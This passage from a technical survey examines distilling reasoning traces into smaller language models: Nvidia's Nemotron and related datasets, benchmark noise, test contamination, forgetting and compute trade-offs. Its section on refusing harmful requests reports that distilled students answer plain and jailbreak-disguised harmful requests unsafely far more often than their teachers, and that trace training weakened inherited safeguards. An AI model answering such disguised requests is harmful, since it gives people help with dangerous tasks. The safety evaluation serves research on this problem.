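| Code | 991,706 | 9,117,177 |
| Science | 708,920 | 0 |
| Chat | 8,574 | 31,218 |

The set also had about 88,000 examples on safety and following instructions. Nvidia included short answers from models that don't reason at length, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so that users could turn reasoning on or off with a one-line instruction.

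Nvidia's set has more than six times as many traces as DeepSeek's and over three times as many as OpenThoughts3. It has 70 times as many science examples as DeepSeek's. For mathematics, R1 answered each problem 16 times, and a Qwen model removed the solutions with wrong final answers. Where a problem had no known answer, Nvidia treated R1's most common answer as correct.

Nvidia trained Nano on the reasoning traces for four passes. It trained Super for only one pass over the full set, at a low learning rate, which Bercovich and colleagues attribute to limits on computing power and time. Smaller trials had suggested that three or four passes at a higher rate would work better. Ultra's training became numerically unstable after the first pass, and the team had to reset part of the training software's state before continuing.

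### Scores before and after

The table shows each model before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after all later stages. For the 8B models, the AIME 2025 column covers only the first of that year's two exams.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.0 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.8 |
| Nano after SFT | 62.5 | 51.6 | 53.5 | – |
| Nano, final | 61.3 | 47.1 | 54.1 | 46.6 |
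| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 25.8 | 6.7 | 50.5 | – |
| Super after SFT | 63.3 | 50.0 | 63.8 | 40.9 |
| Super, final | 67.5 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 20.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 | – |
| Ultra after SFT | 74.6 | 60.4 | 66.4 | 60.6 |
| Ultra, final | 80.8 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 66.3 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Nano solves about 15 more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems than Llama 3.1 8B, and about three more than DeepSeek's Llama student of the same size. Nano's gain on GPQA Diamond is less certain, because the score Nvidia measured for Llama 3.1 8B is about what random guessing would get. The Qwen team measured 32.8% for the same model, which would make the gain 21 points instead of 29.

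Bercovich and colleagues give no LiveCodeBench scores for the two larger Llama models. The closest baselines are the scores of Super and Ultra with reasoning turned off, 29.7% and 29.0%. With reasoning on, Super scores about 16 points higher and Ultra about 37. Nvidia had trained Super on an earlier version of its code data, and DeepSeek's student from the same Llama model scores 12 points higher than Super.

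The switch also shows how much of the improvement depends on long traces. With reasoning off, Nano scores 3.0% on AIME 2024, Super 16.7% and Ultra 20.0%, no better than the original Llama models. But on GPQA Diamond, Ultra scores 56.6% with reasoning off, 13 points above Llama 3.1 405B. So more than a third of its 33-point gain in science doesn't require long reasoning, and probably comes from the additional pretraining and the rest of the fine-tuning.

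### Did Ultra pass its teacher?

After SFT, Ultra still scored below R1 on all four tests, by about five points on three and almost ten on AIME 2025. It had closed between 82% and 91% of the gap on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Nvidia then trained Ultra, but not the smaller models, with a long round of RL aimed at scientific reasoning.

Nvidia had Super attempt each RL question eight times and discarded those it solved in at least three quarters of its attempts. Ultra then worked through the rest, roughly from easier to harder, with 16 attempts at each question. Llama 3.3 70B checked Ultra's answers against the known ones. The run took 140,000 GPU hours on H100 chips, or about ten days on the 576 that Nvidia used. At $2 per GPU hour, that would cost $280,000. This RL run, which took Ultra past its teacher, R1, used almost the same number of GPU hours as DeepSeek had used on R1-Zero and R1 together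 (142,000).

Ultra's final scores are higher than R1's on all four tests, but only its lead on GPQA Diamond is substantial, at about nine questions out of 198. It leads by less than one problem on each of the two AIME exams and by about one problem out of 279 on LiveCodeBench. Nvidia also chose which saved versions of its models to release partly by their scores on some of these tests, which could produce leads that small. Artificial Analysis measured lower scores for Ultra than Nvidia did, 73% on GPQA Diamond and 64% on AIME 2025, according to Opper's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra 253B v1* page. Ultra seems to have matched R1 in mathematics and code and probably passed it in science, but it did both only after RL.

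The scientific RL may not account for all of Ultra's improvement after SFT. Super and Ultra both had shorter RL stages afterwards, which trained them to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Super had no other RL, yet it gained 10 points on AIME 2025 and 4.6 on LiveCodeBench after SFT. Ultra gained only slightly more, 12.1 and 5.7. The gap was larger on GPQA Diamond, where Ultra gained 9.6 points and Super gained 2.9. SFT had also lowered Super's instruction-following score from 92.1% to 81.9%, and the later RL stages brought it back up to 89.2%.

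Bercovich and colleagues argue that distillation "inherently sets an upper bound" on the student. Their result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they started RL from an earlier saved version of Ultra even though later ones scored higher. SFT alone may have brought the model closer to R1 than the table shows. The OpenThoughts student that classified court opinions also beat R1 without RL, although on a narrow task.

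### OpenMathReasoning

Nvidia also released large sets of traces in mathematics and code, and tested them on Qwen2.5 models. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenMathReasoning, which has 540,000 problems from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. Almost half were originally proof problems, which a language model rewrote as questions with a checkable answer. R1 wrote 2.7 million of the 3.2 million traces, and QwQ-32B wrote the rest.

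The dataset also contains 1.7 million solutions in which a model runs Python code as it reasons. R1 and QwQ-32B didn't write such solutions when asked. LIMO did, probably because training on only 817 examples had left its ability to follow instructions intact. Most of its code was of little use, so the team kept only 15,000 of its 1.2 million solutions. The team then trained QwQ-32B on those, used it to generate better ones, and repeated the process with a 14B model.

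The students started from the same four Qwen2.5 models as DeepSeek's students, but trained on about eight times as many mathematics traces and made six passes through the data instead of two or three. In the team's tests without Python, the 1.5B student scored 61.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.8% for DeepSeek's. The 32B student scored 76.5%, compared with 66.9% for DeepSeek's and 79.1% for R1. The additional training helped the small models most, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more traces from that of longer training.

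With Python, the 32B student practically tied with R1 on both AIME exams. On 196 problems from recent Harvard-MIT tournaments, it scored 59.7%, compared with R1's 53.0%. Although the student was trained without RL, R1 didn't have Python, so the result is better evidence about the value of the tool than about the limits of distillation.

The team had used these same exams to guide its work, so a contest with 50 unpublished problems provides better evidence. An earlier version of the 14B student won that contest by solving 34 of the problems under strict limits on time and hardware.

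### OpenCodeReasoning

Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected 28,904 programming-contest questions for *OpenCodeReasoning* and had R1 write 736,712 Python solutions, each with its trace. The table compares their students with DeepSeek's and also gives AIME 2025 scores for the OpenMathReasoning students working without Python.

| Size | AIME 2025, DeepSeek | AIME 2025, Nvidia | LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek | LiveCodeBench, Nvidia |
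|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 21.4 | 49.5 | – | – |
| 7B | 38.6 | 61.2 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
| 14B | 48.4 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| 32B | 51.8 | 62.5 | 58.1 | 61.7 |
| R1 (teacher) | 64.3 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

Nvidia had an advantage in the 7B comparison on code because DeepSeek had started from a model specialised in mathematics. At 32B, where both companies started from general models, Nvidia's lead is less than four points.

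Ahmad and colleagues grew the dataset in stages from 25,000 to 736,000 examples, and the student's LiveCodeBench score was still rising at the largest size. They conclude that a small set may be enough to make a model reason, but that top results in code need far more data than s1 or LIMO used. The biggest improvement came at the last stage, which added many new questions as well as more answers, so the results show the value of a larger and more varied set rather than of size alone.

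Nvidia's researchers also tried training on traces that led to faulty programs. A 14B student trained on 151,000 solutions that passed their tests scored 47.0% on LiveCodeBench, while one trained on the same number of failed solutions scored 52.3%. The failed solutions came from harder questions, and that difficulty apparently mattered more than whether the program worked. Training on all 445,000 solutions gave 54.1%. *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025) added a much larger dataset that includes critiques of the solutions.

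### More questions or more answers

A third Nvidia project separated the number of questions from the number of answers to each. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven sets of R1's mathematics and code traces, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million. They fitted the results with

z = a log₂ x + b log₂ y + c

where x is the number of questions, y is the average number of answers per question, and z is the average score on two AIME exams and two LiveCodeBench selections. They found a = 4.8 and b = 2.6, and concluded that new questions probably help more than new answers.

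Liu and colleagues rescaled both logarithms by how much they varied across the seven sets before fitting the formula. Each coefficient therefore depends on that spread, and the 4.8 doesn't mean that doubling the questions adds 4.8 points. The formula fits closely, but seven data points are few for fitting three numbers. More answers also clearly helped. When the team roughly doubled the answers per question while keeping the questions similar, the AIME 2025 score rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

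### RL on smaller students

Liu and colleagues then applied RL to the student trained on the largest set. Its score rose from 62.0% to 72.6% on AIME 2024 and from 48.8% to 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, still well below R1 on both. A student trained on a smaller set started 6.6 points behind on AIME 2024 but finished only 1.6 points behind after mathematics RL. An outsider who can afford RL can therefore make up much of the disadvantage of a mediocre set of traces.

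In December 2025, a small student model outperformed a much stronger teacher, but only in code. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen3-14B mainly on traces from R1 and its successor R1-0528. They then ran RL in stages, on human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, programming contests and software repair.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
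|---|---|---|---|
| Student after SFT | 81.1 | 68.3 | 66.1 |
| Student after RL | 83.3 | 69.6 | 77.5 |
| R1-0528 (teacher) | 87.5 | 81.0 | 74.8 |

Before RL, the student was almost nine points behind its teacher on LiveCodeBench, and afterwards it was almost three points ahead. It stayed behind in mathematics, despite an RL stage for that subject, and in science, which had no RL stage of its own. It fixed 43.1% of the real software faults in the SWE-bench Verified test, compared with the teacher's 57.6%. In these cases, RL took a student clearly past its teacher in only one subject at a time.

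### Llama 3.3 70B after seven months

Nvidia released Nano almost eight months after Llama 3.1 came out, while s1 and LIMO followed Qwen2.5 by four or five months. But R1 had existed for only the last two of those eight months, so most of the delay was the wait for a suitable teacher model. Meta could not have known in July 2024 when one would appear.

On 25 July 2025, about seven months after Meta published Llama 3.3 70B, Nvidia released a new version of Super, again derived from that model. It scores 82.7% on AIME 2025 and 72.0% on GPQA Diamond, according to Nvidia's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5*. In March, models built from the same Llama weights had gone from 6.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2025. Nvidia's *Build More Accurate and Efficient AI Agents* attributes the new version's improvement to Ultra's training method and additional reasoning data. Nvidia also let it write up to 64,000 tokens,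 twice the earlier limit, which may account for some of the rise.

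## Whether the gains held up on re-testing

Most of the reported scores came from the groups that trained the models. Each group chose its own prompts and token limits, and some ran each exam only once. Outside researchers have since tested many of these models under the same conditions. The large gains in mathematics held up, including on exams written after the starting models were released, but many smaller differences between models did not. Several of the trained models also did worse than their starting models on other tasks.

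A gain that reappears on a new exam can still stop mattering once better models are free to download. That affects how large a release margin should be, but not whether the gain was real.

### How far chance can move a score

If a model has probability p of solving each of n problems, the standard error of its score in a single run is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model with 50% accuracy on AIME's 30 questions, the standard error of the score is √(0.25 / 30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 13 points, so a gap has to reach roughly 25 points, or two standard errors, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. s1's published gain on AIME 2024, from 26.7% to 50.0% with one run of each model, is 23.3 points, just short of that threshold.

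Part of this error comes from the model, which may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, and part comes from which problems happen to be on the exam. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran DeepSeek's 7B student ten times on AIME 2024. It averaged 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. Since variances add, the choice of problems accounts for √(9.1² − 6.3²), or about 6.6 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the model's part from 6.3 points to 2.0, but only more problems can reduce the other 6.6. Testing two models on the same exam removes some of the error due to the choice of problems from the comparison, because a hard exam lowers both scores.

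Hochlehnert and colleagues also varied the test conditions for models with 1.5B and 7B parameters. The top-p setting in the table controls how many unlikely tokens the program excludes.

| What changed | Largest reported effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 |
| Temperature | 15 |
| Top-p | 8 |
| Hardware | 8 |
| Test software | 4.5 |

Scores varied with hardware when the same models ran on five computer clusters. On AIME 2024, the score of DeepSeek's 7B student varied by 6 points, and that of one of the 1.5B models by 8. Lowering the token limit also reduced scores, and it hurts a student more than its starting model because the starting model writes much less.

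None of these effects is large enough to produce a gain of 40 points, but several could produce or hide a gain of five points. Many comparisons between competing training sets depend on differences of about that size.

### The students under common test conditions

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested the published models under fixed conditions, with ten runs for each AIME exam and three for MATH-500. All the student models in this table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The s1.1-7B model is a smaller version of s1.1.

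| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| s1.1-7B | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 20.3 | 18.0 | 84.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 53.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 |

Every student model beat the starting model on all three tests. OpenThinker-7B's AIME scores were within about a point of those its builders had published. OpenThinker2-7B scored almost 8 points lower than published on AIME 2024 but 2 points higher on AIME 2025. Bespoke-Stratos-7B had shown no gain on AIME 2024 in the OpenThoughts team's test, but in the re-test it gained 8 points on AIME 2024 and almost 11 on AIME 2025. Its 17,000 traces did help a 7B model, though far less than the later sets did.

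Hochlehnert and colleagues found that OpenThinker2-7B scored lower than its predecessor on MATH-500 and on two other tests that its builders had not reported. They take this as a sign that the builders had fitted their data to the tests they did report. The drop may instead come from the test conditions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the same model at 88.4% on MATH-500, almost seven points higher than Hochlehnert and colleagues did.

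Huan and colleagues also tested the 32B students, averaging ten answers per AIME problem and three per question on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 49.0 |
| s1.1 | 59.0 | 44.0 | 59.9 | 58.2 |
| LIMO | 56.7 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 58.7 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 76.3 | 57.7 | 63.5 | 71.6 |

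s1.1 gained 42 points on AIME 2024, so the doubt about s1's single run doesn't extend to its successor. LIMO's AIME scores matched the published ones to within two points. The gains on GPQA Diamond are probably too large, because other groups measured the starting model at 48% to 49.5%. From that baseline, the three students gained between 10 and 16 points.

DeepSeek published no scores for its starting models, but both re-tests included Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model behind its 7B student. On AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the base model at 20.7% and Huan and colleagues at 8.9%, which puts the student's gain at 32 or 48 points. Base models are sensitive to how questions are worded and formatted, which may explain the gap. The two groups agree much more closely on AIME 2025, where they found gains of 30 and 33 points.

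Hochlehnert and colleagues found that s1.1-7B's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 grew from about 6 points with one attempt per problem to 13.5 with ten. On AIME 2025, the lead stayed between 10 and 12 points. This suggests that training on traces did more than make the model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, because in that case the lead should have shrunk with more attempts. But ten attempts is not many, and the starting model might still catch up with a hundred.

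Small RL projects did much worse on re-testing than the distilled students. The Open-RS team applied RL to DeepSeek's 1.5B student and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. In the re-test, all three Open-RS models scored within three points of that student on both AIME exams. Three other projects applied RL to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their models scored 2 to 10 points above it on AIME 2024, but no more than 2 points above it on AIME 2025.

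Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that current RL methods are very prone to overfitting. Their evidence comes mostly from low-budget runs, and they limited the models built on Qwen2.5-Math to 4,096 tokens per answer but allowed the students 32,768. Two RL models did hold up on AIME 2025. DeepScaleR, also built on DeepSeek's 1.5B student, gained 8 points, and Open Reasoner Zero gained almost 16 over the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

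The re-test with the most samples supports the claim that better traces kept raising the scores of small models. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers to each of 120 problems from four competitions, three of them held in 2025. OpenThinker3-1.5B averaged 43.4%, against 25.3% for DeepSeek's student of the same size. OpenThinker2-32B averaged 59.8% and a revised LIMO 53.5%. The re-test did not include the starting models.

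### Test problems in the pretraining data

MATH-500 is much less noisy than AIME, with a standard error of only 1.3 points at a score of 90%. But many of its problems were evidently in the pretraining data of Qwen2.5, the starting point for most of the student models.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. One prompt ended with "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which is about powers of 2, and then answered it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question. The table shows how often each model reproduced the exact ending when given the first 60% of a problem's text.

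| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both Qwen models had memorized many older problems but none from the two tests that appeared after their release. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each question.

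A second experiment shows how such memorization can inflate a measured gain. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL with random rewards, which can't teach it any mathematics. Its MATH-500 score still rose noticeably. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards reliably improved its performance, but random rewards did not. They conclude that the training had mainly prompted the model to retrieve answers it had memorized. They did not test trace distillation, but it could have the same effect.

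MATH-500 gains are therefore weak evidence of better reasoning in students built on Qwen2.5, which include s1, LIMO, the OpenThinker models and DeepSeek's four Qwen students. AIME 2024 is less affected. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 6 of its 30 problems, so recall might add up to 20 points, but only if the model also remembered all six answers. Among the Qwen2.5 models, Wu and colleagues tested only 7B versions. The 32B versions may have memorized more, since larger models generally do.

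The AIME 2025 results don't have this problem, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 five months before the exam. In the two re-tests, gains on AIME 2025 range from 4 points for s1.1-7B, in the less favourable test, to 47 points for OpenThinker3-7B. The OpenThoughts team's held-out results on a second 2025 competition also show gains.

Most student models score 10 to 19 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. Recall of the 2024 problems may explain some of the drop. But Nvidia's Nano also fell by 14 points, and it was built on the Llama model that could complete none of the AIME 2024 problems. The 2025 problems were probably just harder, although Nano's 2025 score covers only half the exam.

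An exam protects against leakage only if it is newer than the starting model. Qwen3 came out after AIME 2025, so the students that DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud later built on Qwen3 models need newer tests. Hariri and colleagues used five further competitions from 2025 and 2026, including AIME 2026, but tested only two newer models on them, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Those results don't directly show how the students would perform.

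### Forgetting and instruction following

To test how training on mathematics affects other skills, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with SFT on Qwen3-32B's traces, leaving out those with wrong answers, and the other with RL, rewarding each correct answer.

| Test | Base model | SFT on traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
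| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Training on traces (SFT) and RL gave almost the same gains in mathematics and science. On the other four tests, the SFT model scored well below the base model, while the RL model improved or held steady. Huan and colleagues conclude that SFT often makes a model forget general skills and that RL preserves them.

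The lowest scores probably exaggerate the loss. HaluEval asks for a yes or no, so a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would still get about half the questions right. A score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring program couldn't find the answer. Turning on reasoning in Alibaba's own Qwen3-14B also lowers its scores, from 70.7% to 5.5% on HaluEval and from 90.5% to 42.9% on IFEval. The weights are the same in both runs, so forgetting can't explain the drop.

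One of the paper's examples suggests what went wrong. The model must repeat the request, with no words before it, and then write a resignation email. The RL model does this. The SFT model begins, "Okay, so I need to write an email", and goes on for thousands of tokens about how to comply. If the scoring program counts the trace as part of the answer, any model that thinks aloud fails this instruction. But the SFT model also kept returning to the same points, which is a fault whether or not the trace is scored.

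Two other results point to real losses. Qwen3-14B scores 81.0% on LiveCodeBench with reasoning on, so long traces don't disrupt the scoring there, and something else must have caused the SFT model's drop of almost 8 points. Huan and colleagues also trained a third copy by SFT on answers that Qwen3-32B generated with reasoning turned off. This copy had no long traces to imitate, but its IFEval score fell to 41.4%.

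The published students show a wide range of losses on IFEval in the same tests.

| Model | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.1 |
| LIMO | 75.9 |
| s1.1 | 52.8 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.0 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 47.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 41.4 |
| s1.1-7B | 40.2 |

LIMO and s1.1 each trained on about a thousand examples, but LIMO lost only 3 points while s1.1 lost 26, so a small training set doesn't by itself prevent the loss. Other groups measured losses of 7 points for DeepSeek's 32B student and 10 for Nvidia's Super after SFT, which suggests that large students lose less than most of these figures imply. For a large student, a loss of about 10 points is more plausible than one of 30.

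Size also affected how well the students kept other skills. On LiveCodeBench, s1.1 gained 9 points over its starting model, while s1.1-7B fell from 32.9% to 10.7%. The 32B students retained their knowledge well. When Hariri and colleagues ran 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 67.1%, and s1.1, LIMO, OpenThinker-32B and Bespoke-Stratos-32B scored between 64.2% and 67.4%. DeepSeek's students did much worse, but its 1.5B model's score of 3.1% is below random guessing, which again suggests a fault in reading the answers.

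The amount of SFT matters too. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tracked models throughout training and found that SFT at first improved reasoning on unfamiliar tasks but later worsened it. RL afterwards restored most of the lost performance. Stopping SFT sooner may therefore avoid some of the loss.

The reason RL does less damage is less clear. Huan and colleagues argue that RL changes the model less, and they found that it altered token probabilities much less than SFT did. But the model's internal activity on the non-reasoning tests shifted by nearly the same amount with both methods, 36.9 for RL and 38.2 for SFT on their scale. They also used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. Those rates are in line with common practice for each method, but the experiment therefore compares two typical recipes and doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal.

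These findings seem to contradict Hochlehnert and colleagues, who report that SFT generalizes better than RL, but the two groups tested different kinds of generalization. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested new problems in mathematics, the subject of the training, and the students did well. The losses appear on tasks unlike the training data. They offer little reassurance to someone assessing how dangerous a model could become, since a person who wants one particular skill can accept a model that has become worse at unrelated tasks, such as writing emails.

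### Refusing harmful requests

DeepSeek's student models also showed the rise in harmful answers that the OpenThoughts team measured in its own. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models 310 plainly harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 requests from WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. A classifier model, Llama-Guard, labelled each response safe or unsafe. In a trial, its labels had matched those of human judges 88% of the time. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

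| Model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2 | 48.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8 | 54.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3 | 67.2 |
| R1 | 84.7 | 62.8 |
| Sky-T1-32B-Flash | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 97.1 | 64.0 |

On the plain requests, every student was far less safe than R1. The students' traces came from an earlier checkpoint, before DeepSeek rewarded harmless answers in R1's last round of RL. Sky-T1 shows a similar gap, giving safe responses to only 51.4% of the plain requests, compared with 97.1% for its teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview. The version of Sky-T1 tested had also been trained to shorten its answers. Learning mathematics and code from a cautious teacher evidently doesn't make a student cautious too.

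These figures don't show a loss of safety for five of DeepSeek's six students, because those five started from base models with no safety training. The 70B student started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and training on traces weakened Meta's safeguards without removing them. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two models' responses in 350 cases, and it judged the starting model safer in 45.7% of them and the student safer in 32.3%.

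Part of the problem is in the traces. Across DeepSeek's models, 22.4% of the responses to StrongReject had a safe final answer after an unsafe trace. An ordinary instruct model produces no trace, so a comparison based on whole responses puts the students at a disadvantage. Forcing the models to leave the trace empty improved safety more than any other change Jiang and colleagues tried that needed no training.

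Further training can also repair some of the damage. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two reasoning models on a set of safe reasoning traces they had built, and both became safer while keeping their performance on six mathematics and code tests. But this protects the public only if whoever trains the student chooses to do it, and someone who wants help with a harmful task has no reason to.

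## Trace training compared with ordinary fine-tuning at equal compute

Most of the gains described so far are measured against the student's starting model. But the student has also had extra training and uses many more tokens per answer, so the reasoning in the traces may not account for the whole gain. A stricter test compares the student with a model fine-tuned on short answers from the same teacher. Compute matters too, because a builder could instead fine-tune a larger model on short answers with the compute that long traces require.

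### One teacher with reasoning on and off

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran both comparisons in *Scale or Reason?*, a revised version of their *When Does Reasoning Matter?*. The teacher model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered every training question twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. They then trained one copy of each student model on the short answers and another on the reasoning traces with their answers.

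The short answers often include some working. For one problem about a limit, the teacher wrote 1,417 characters with reasoning off and 11,225 with it on, and reached the same result both times. Overall, the traces were 5 to 20 times longer than the short answers.

The students were base versions of Qwen2.5 with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each trained for one pass on either 1.3 million general questions or 300,000 mathematics questions from Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron data. Three language models judged the final answers by majority vote and ignored the reasoning before them. This avoids the scoring fault that probably exaggerated some of the losses in earlier tests of forgetting.

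The table gives scores after training on the general questions, with the short-answer student first and the trace student second.

| Task type | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | 17.7 / 22.4 | 24.1 / 43.7 | 39.9 / 55.4 | 45.0 / 66.3 | 53.6 / 74.7 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 28.6 / 29.9 | 41.2 / 56.1 | 60.3 / 70.9 | 63.9 / 85.7 | 76.2 / 90.9 |
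| General, open-ended | 24.9 / 41.3 | 37.0 / 60.5 | 52.2 / 64.7 | 56.4 / 70.4 | 66.1 / 74.2 |
| General, multiple choice | 49.6 / 43.5 | 65.2 / 65.0 | 72.0 / 75.6 | 79.1 / 84.2 | 82.3 / 90.4 |

Averaged over the five model sizes, trace training adds 16.4 points on open-ended mathematics, 12.6 on multiple-choice mathematics and 14.9 on general open-ended tasks, which test reading comprehension and instruction following. It adds only 2.1 points on general multiple-choice questions, which test common sense and factual knowledge, where the trace-trained student is behind at 0.5B, ties at 1.5B and leads from 3B upward.

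Training on mathematics questions gave more mixed results. Traces beat short answers on mathematics from 1.5B upward, but on general multiple-choice questions only from 7B. On general open-ended tasks, students trained on traces did worse at every size, by 24 points at 0.5B and 2 points at 14B. Boizard and colleagues attribute this to the trace format, because students trained on short answers to the same mathematics questions stayed competitive on general tasks. But Huan and colleagues had found a large loss in instruction following even after training on short answers, so the format may not be the only cause.

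The traces therefore add a great deal beyond ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of their content from the effect of more training, because a student trained on traces sees many times more tokens. Training a student of the same size on short answers, with enough extra questions to use the same compute, would have tested whether the content matters by itself. The LIMO team found that training on 100,000 short solutions lowered their model's AIME score, which suggests that such a student wouldn't have caught up on hard problems.

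### Equal compute and the 7B crossover

Boizard and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations each student needed for training and for answering the test questions. They then looked for the models on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other model beats on accuracy with the same number of operations or fewer.

Relative to the training compute used, students trained on short answers did much better than students trained on reasoning traces. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B short-answer student roughly matched a 3B trace student while using a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, a 7B short-answer student matched a 1.5B trace student that took 1.6 times as much compute to train.

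Models also use more compute to answer after trace training. The trace students' outputs were about 7 times longer on open-ended tasks and 10 to 15 times longer on multiple-choice ones. Wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, so the small students, which are wrong most often, waste the most compute. Cutting answers off at a set length saved compute but also lowered accuracy.

The paper concludes that trace training is the better use of compute on open-ended tasks from 7B upward, but that on multiple-choice tasks the longer answers still use too much compute at 14B. It contradicts itself on training compute, however. One section reports that no trace student at any size matched a short-answer model given the same training compute, while a later section reports that trace students reach the training-compute frontier from 7B upward.

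The experiment can't settle the comparison at equal training compute for trace students of 3B and above, because the group trained no short-answer model large enough. If a 3B trace student takes five times as much compute to train as a 7B short-answer student, it also takes more than a 14B one, the largest in the study. The comparison therefore depends on extending a curve fitted to five smaller models. Alibaba had published a 32B version of Qwen2.5 that could have provided another point. The 7B crossover is best read as a rough projection, although the group reports the same pattern with one of Nvidia's Super models as the teacher and Google's Gemma 3 models as students.

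Builders can also get much of the benefit with fewer traces. When student models trained first on short answers and then on traces, a set with only 25% traces gave most of the gain on open-ended mathematics. When the two kinds were shuffled together, students trained on 25% to 50% traces improved in mathematics but kept their answers short, while those trained on more than 50% wrote long traces nearly all the time.

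Equal-compute results matter most to a company deciding which model to train and run. Someone who wants the most from one particular downloaded model can train it on traces, which may take little compute; s1 used seven GPU hours. Scores at equal model size are therefore a better guide than scores at equal compute to how far a released model can improve.

### Why factual questions gain less

Boizard and colleagues argue that whether traces are worth the compute depends more on the answer format than on the subject. They compared one open-ended and one multiple-choice test each in law, programming and physics. The students trained on traces were on or near the frontier on the open-ended tests and well behind it on the multiple-choice ones. However, the paired tests differ in more than format. In programming, for example, the open-ended task is to summarize C code, while the multiple-choice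 test consists of exam questions.

The subject clearly affects accuracy, though it affects compute less. At equal size, traces raised accuracy six times as much on multiple-choice mathematics as on general multiple-choice questions. This is partly because the general questions left less room for improvement, since the 7B short-answer student already scored 79% and the teacher 95%. Another likely reason is that factual questions often have few steps to work through, and a long trace can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

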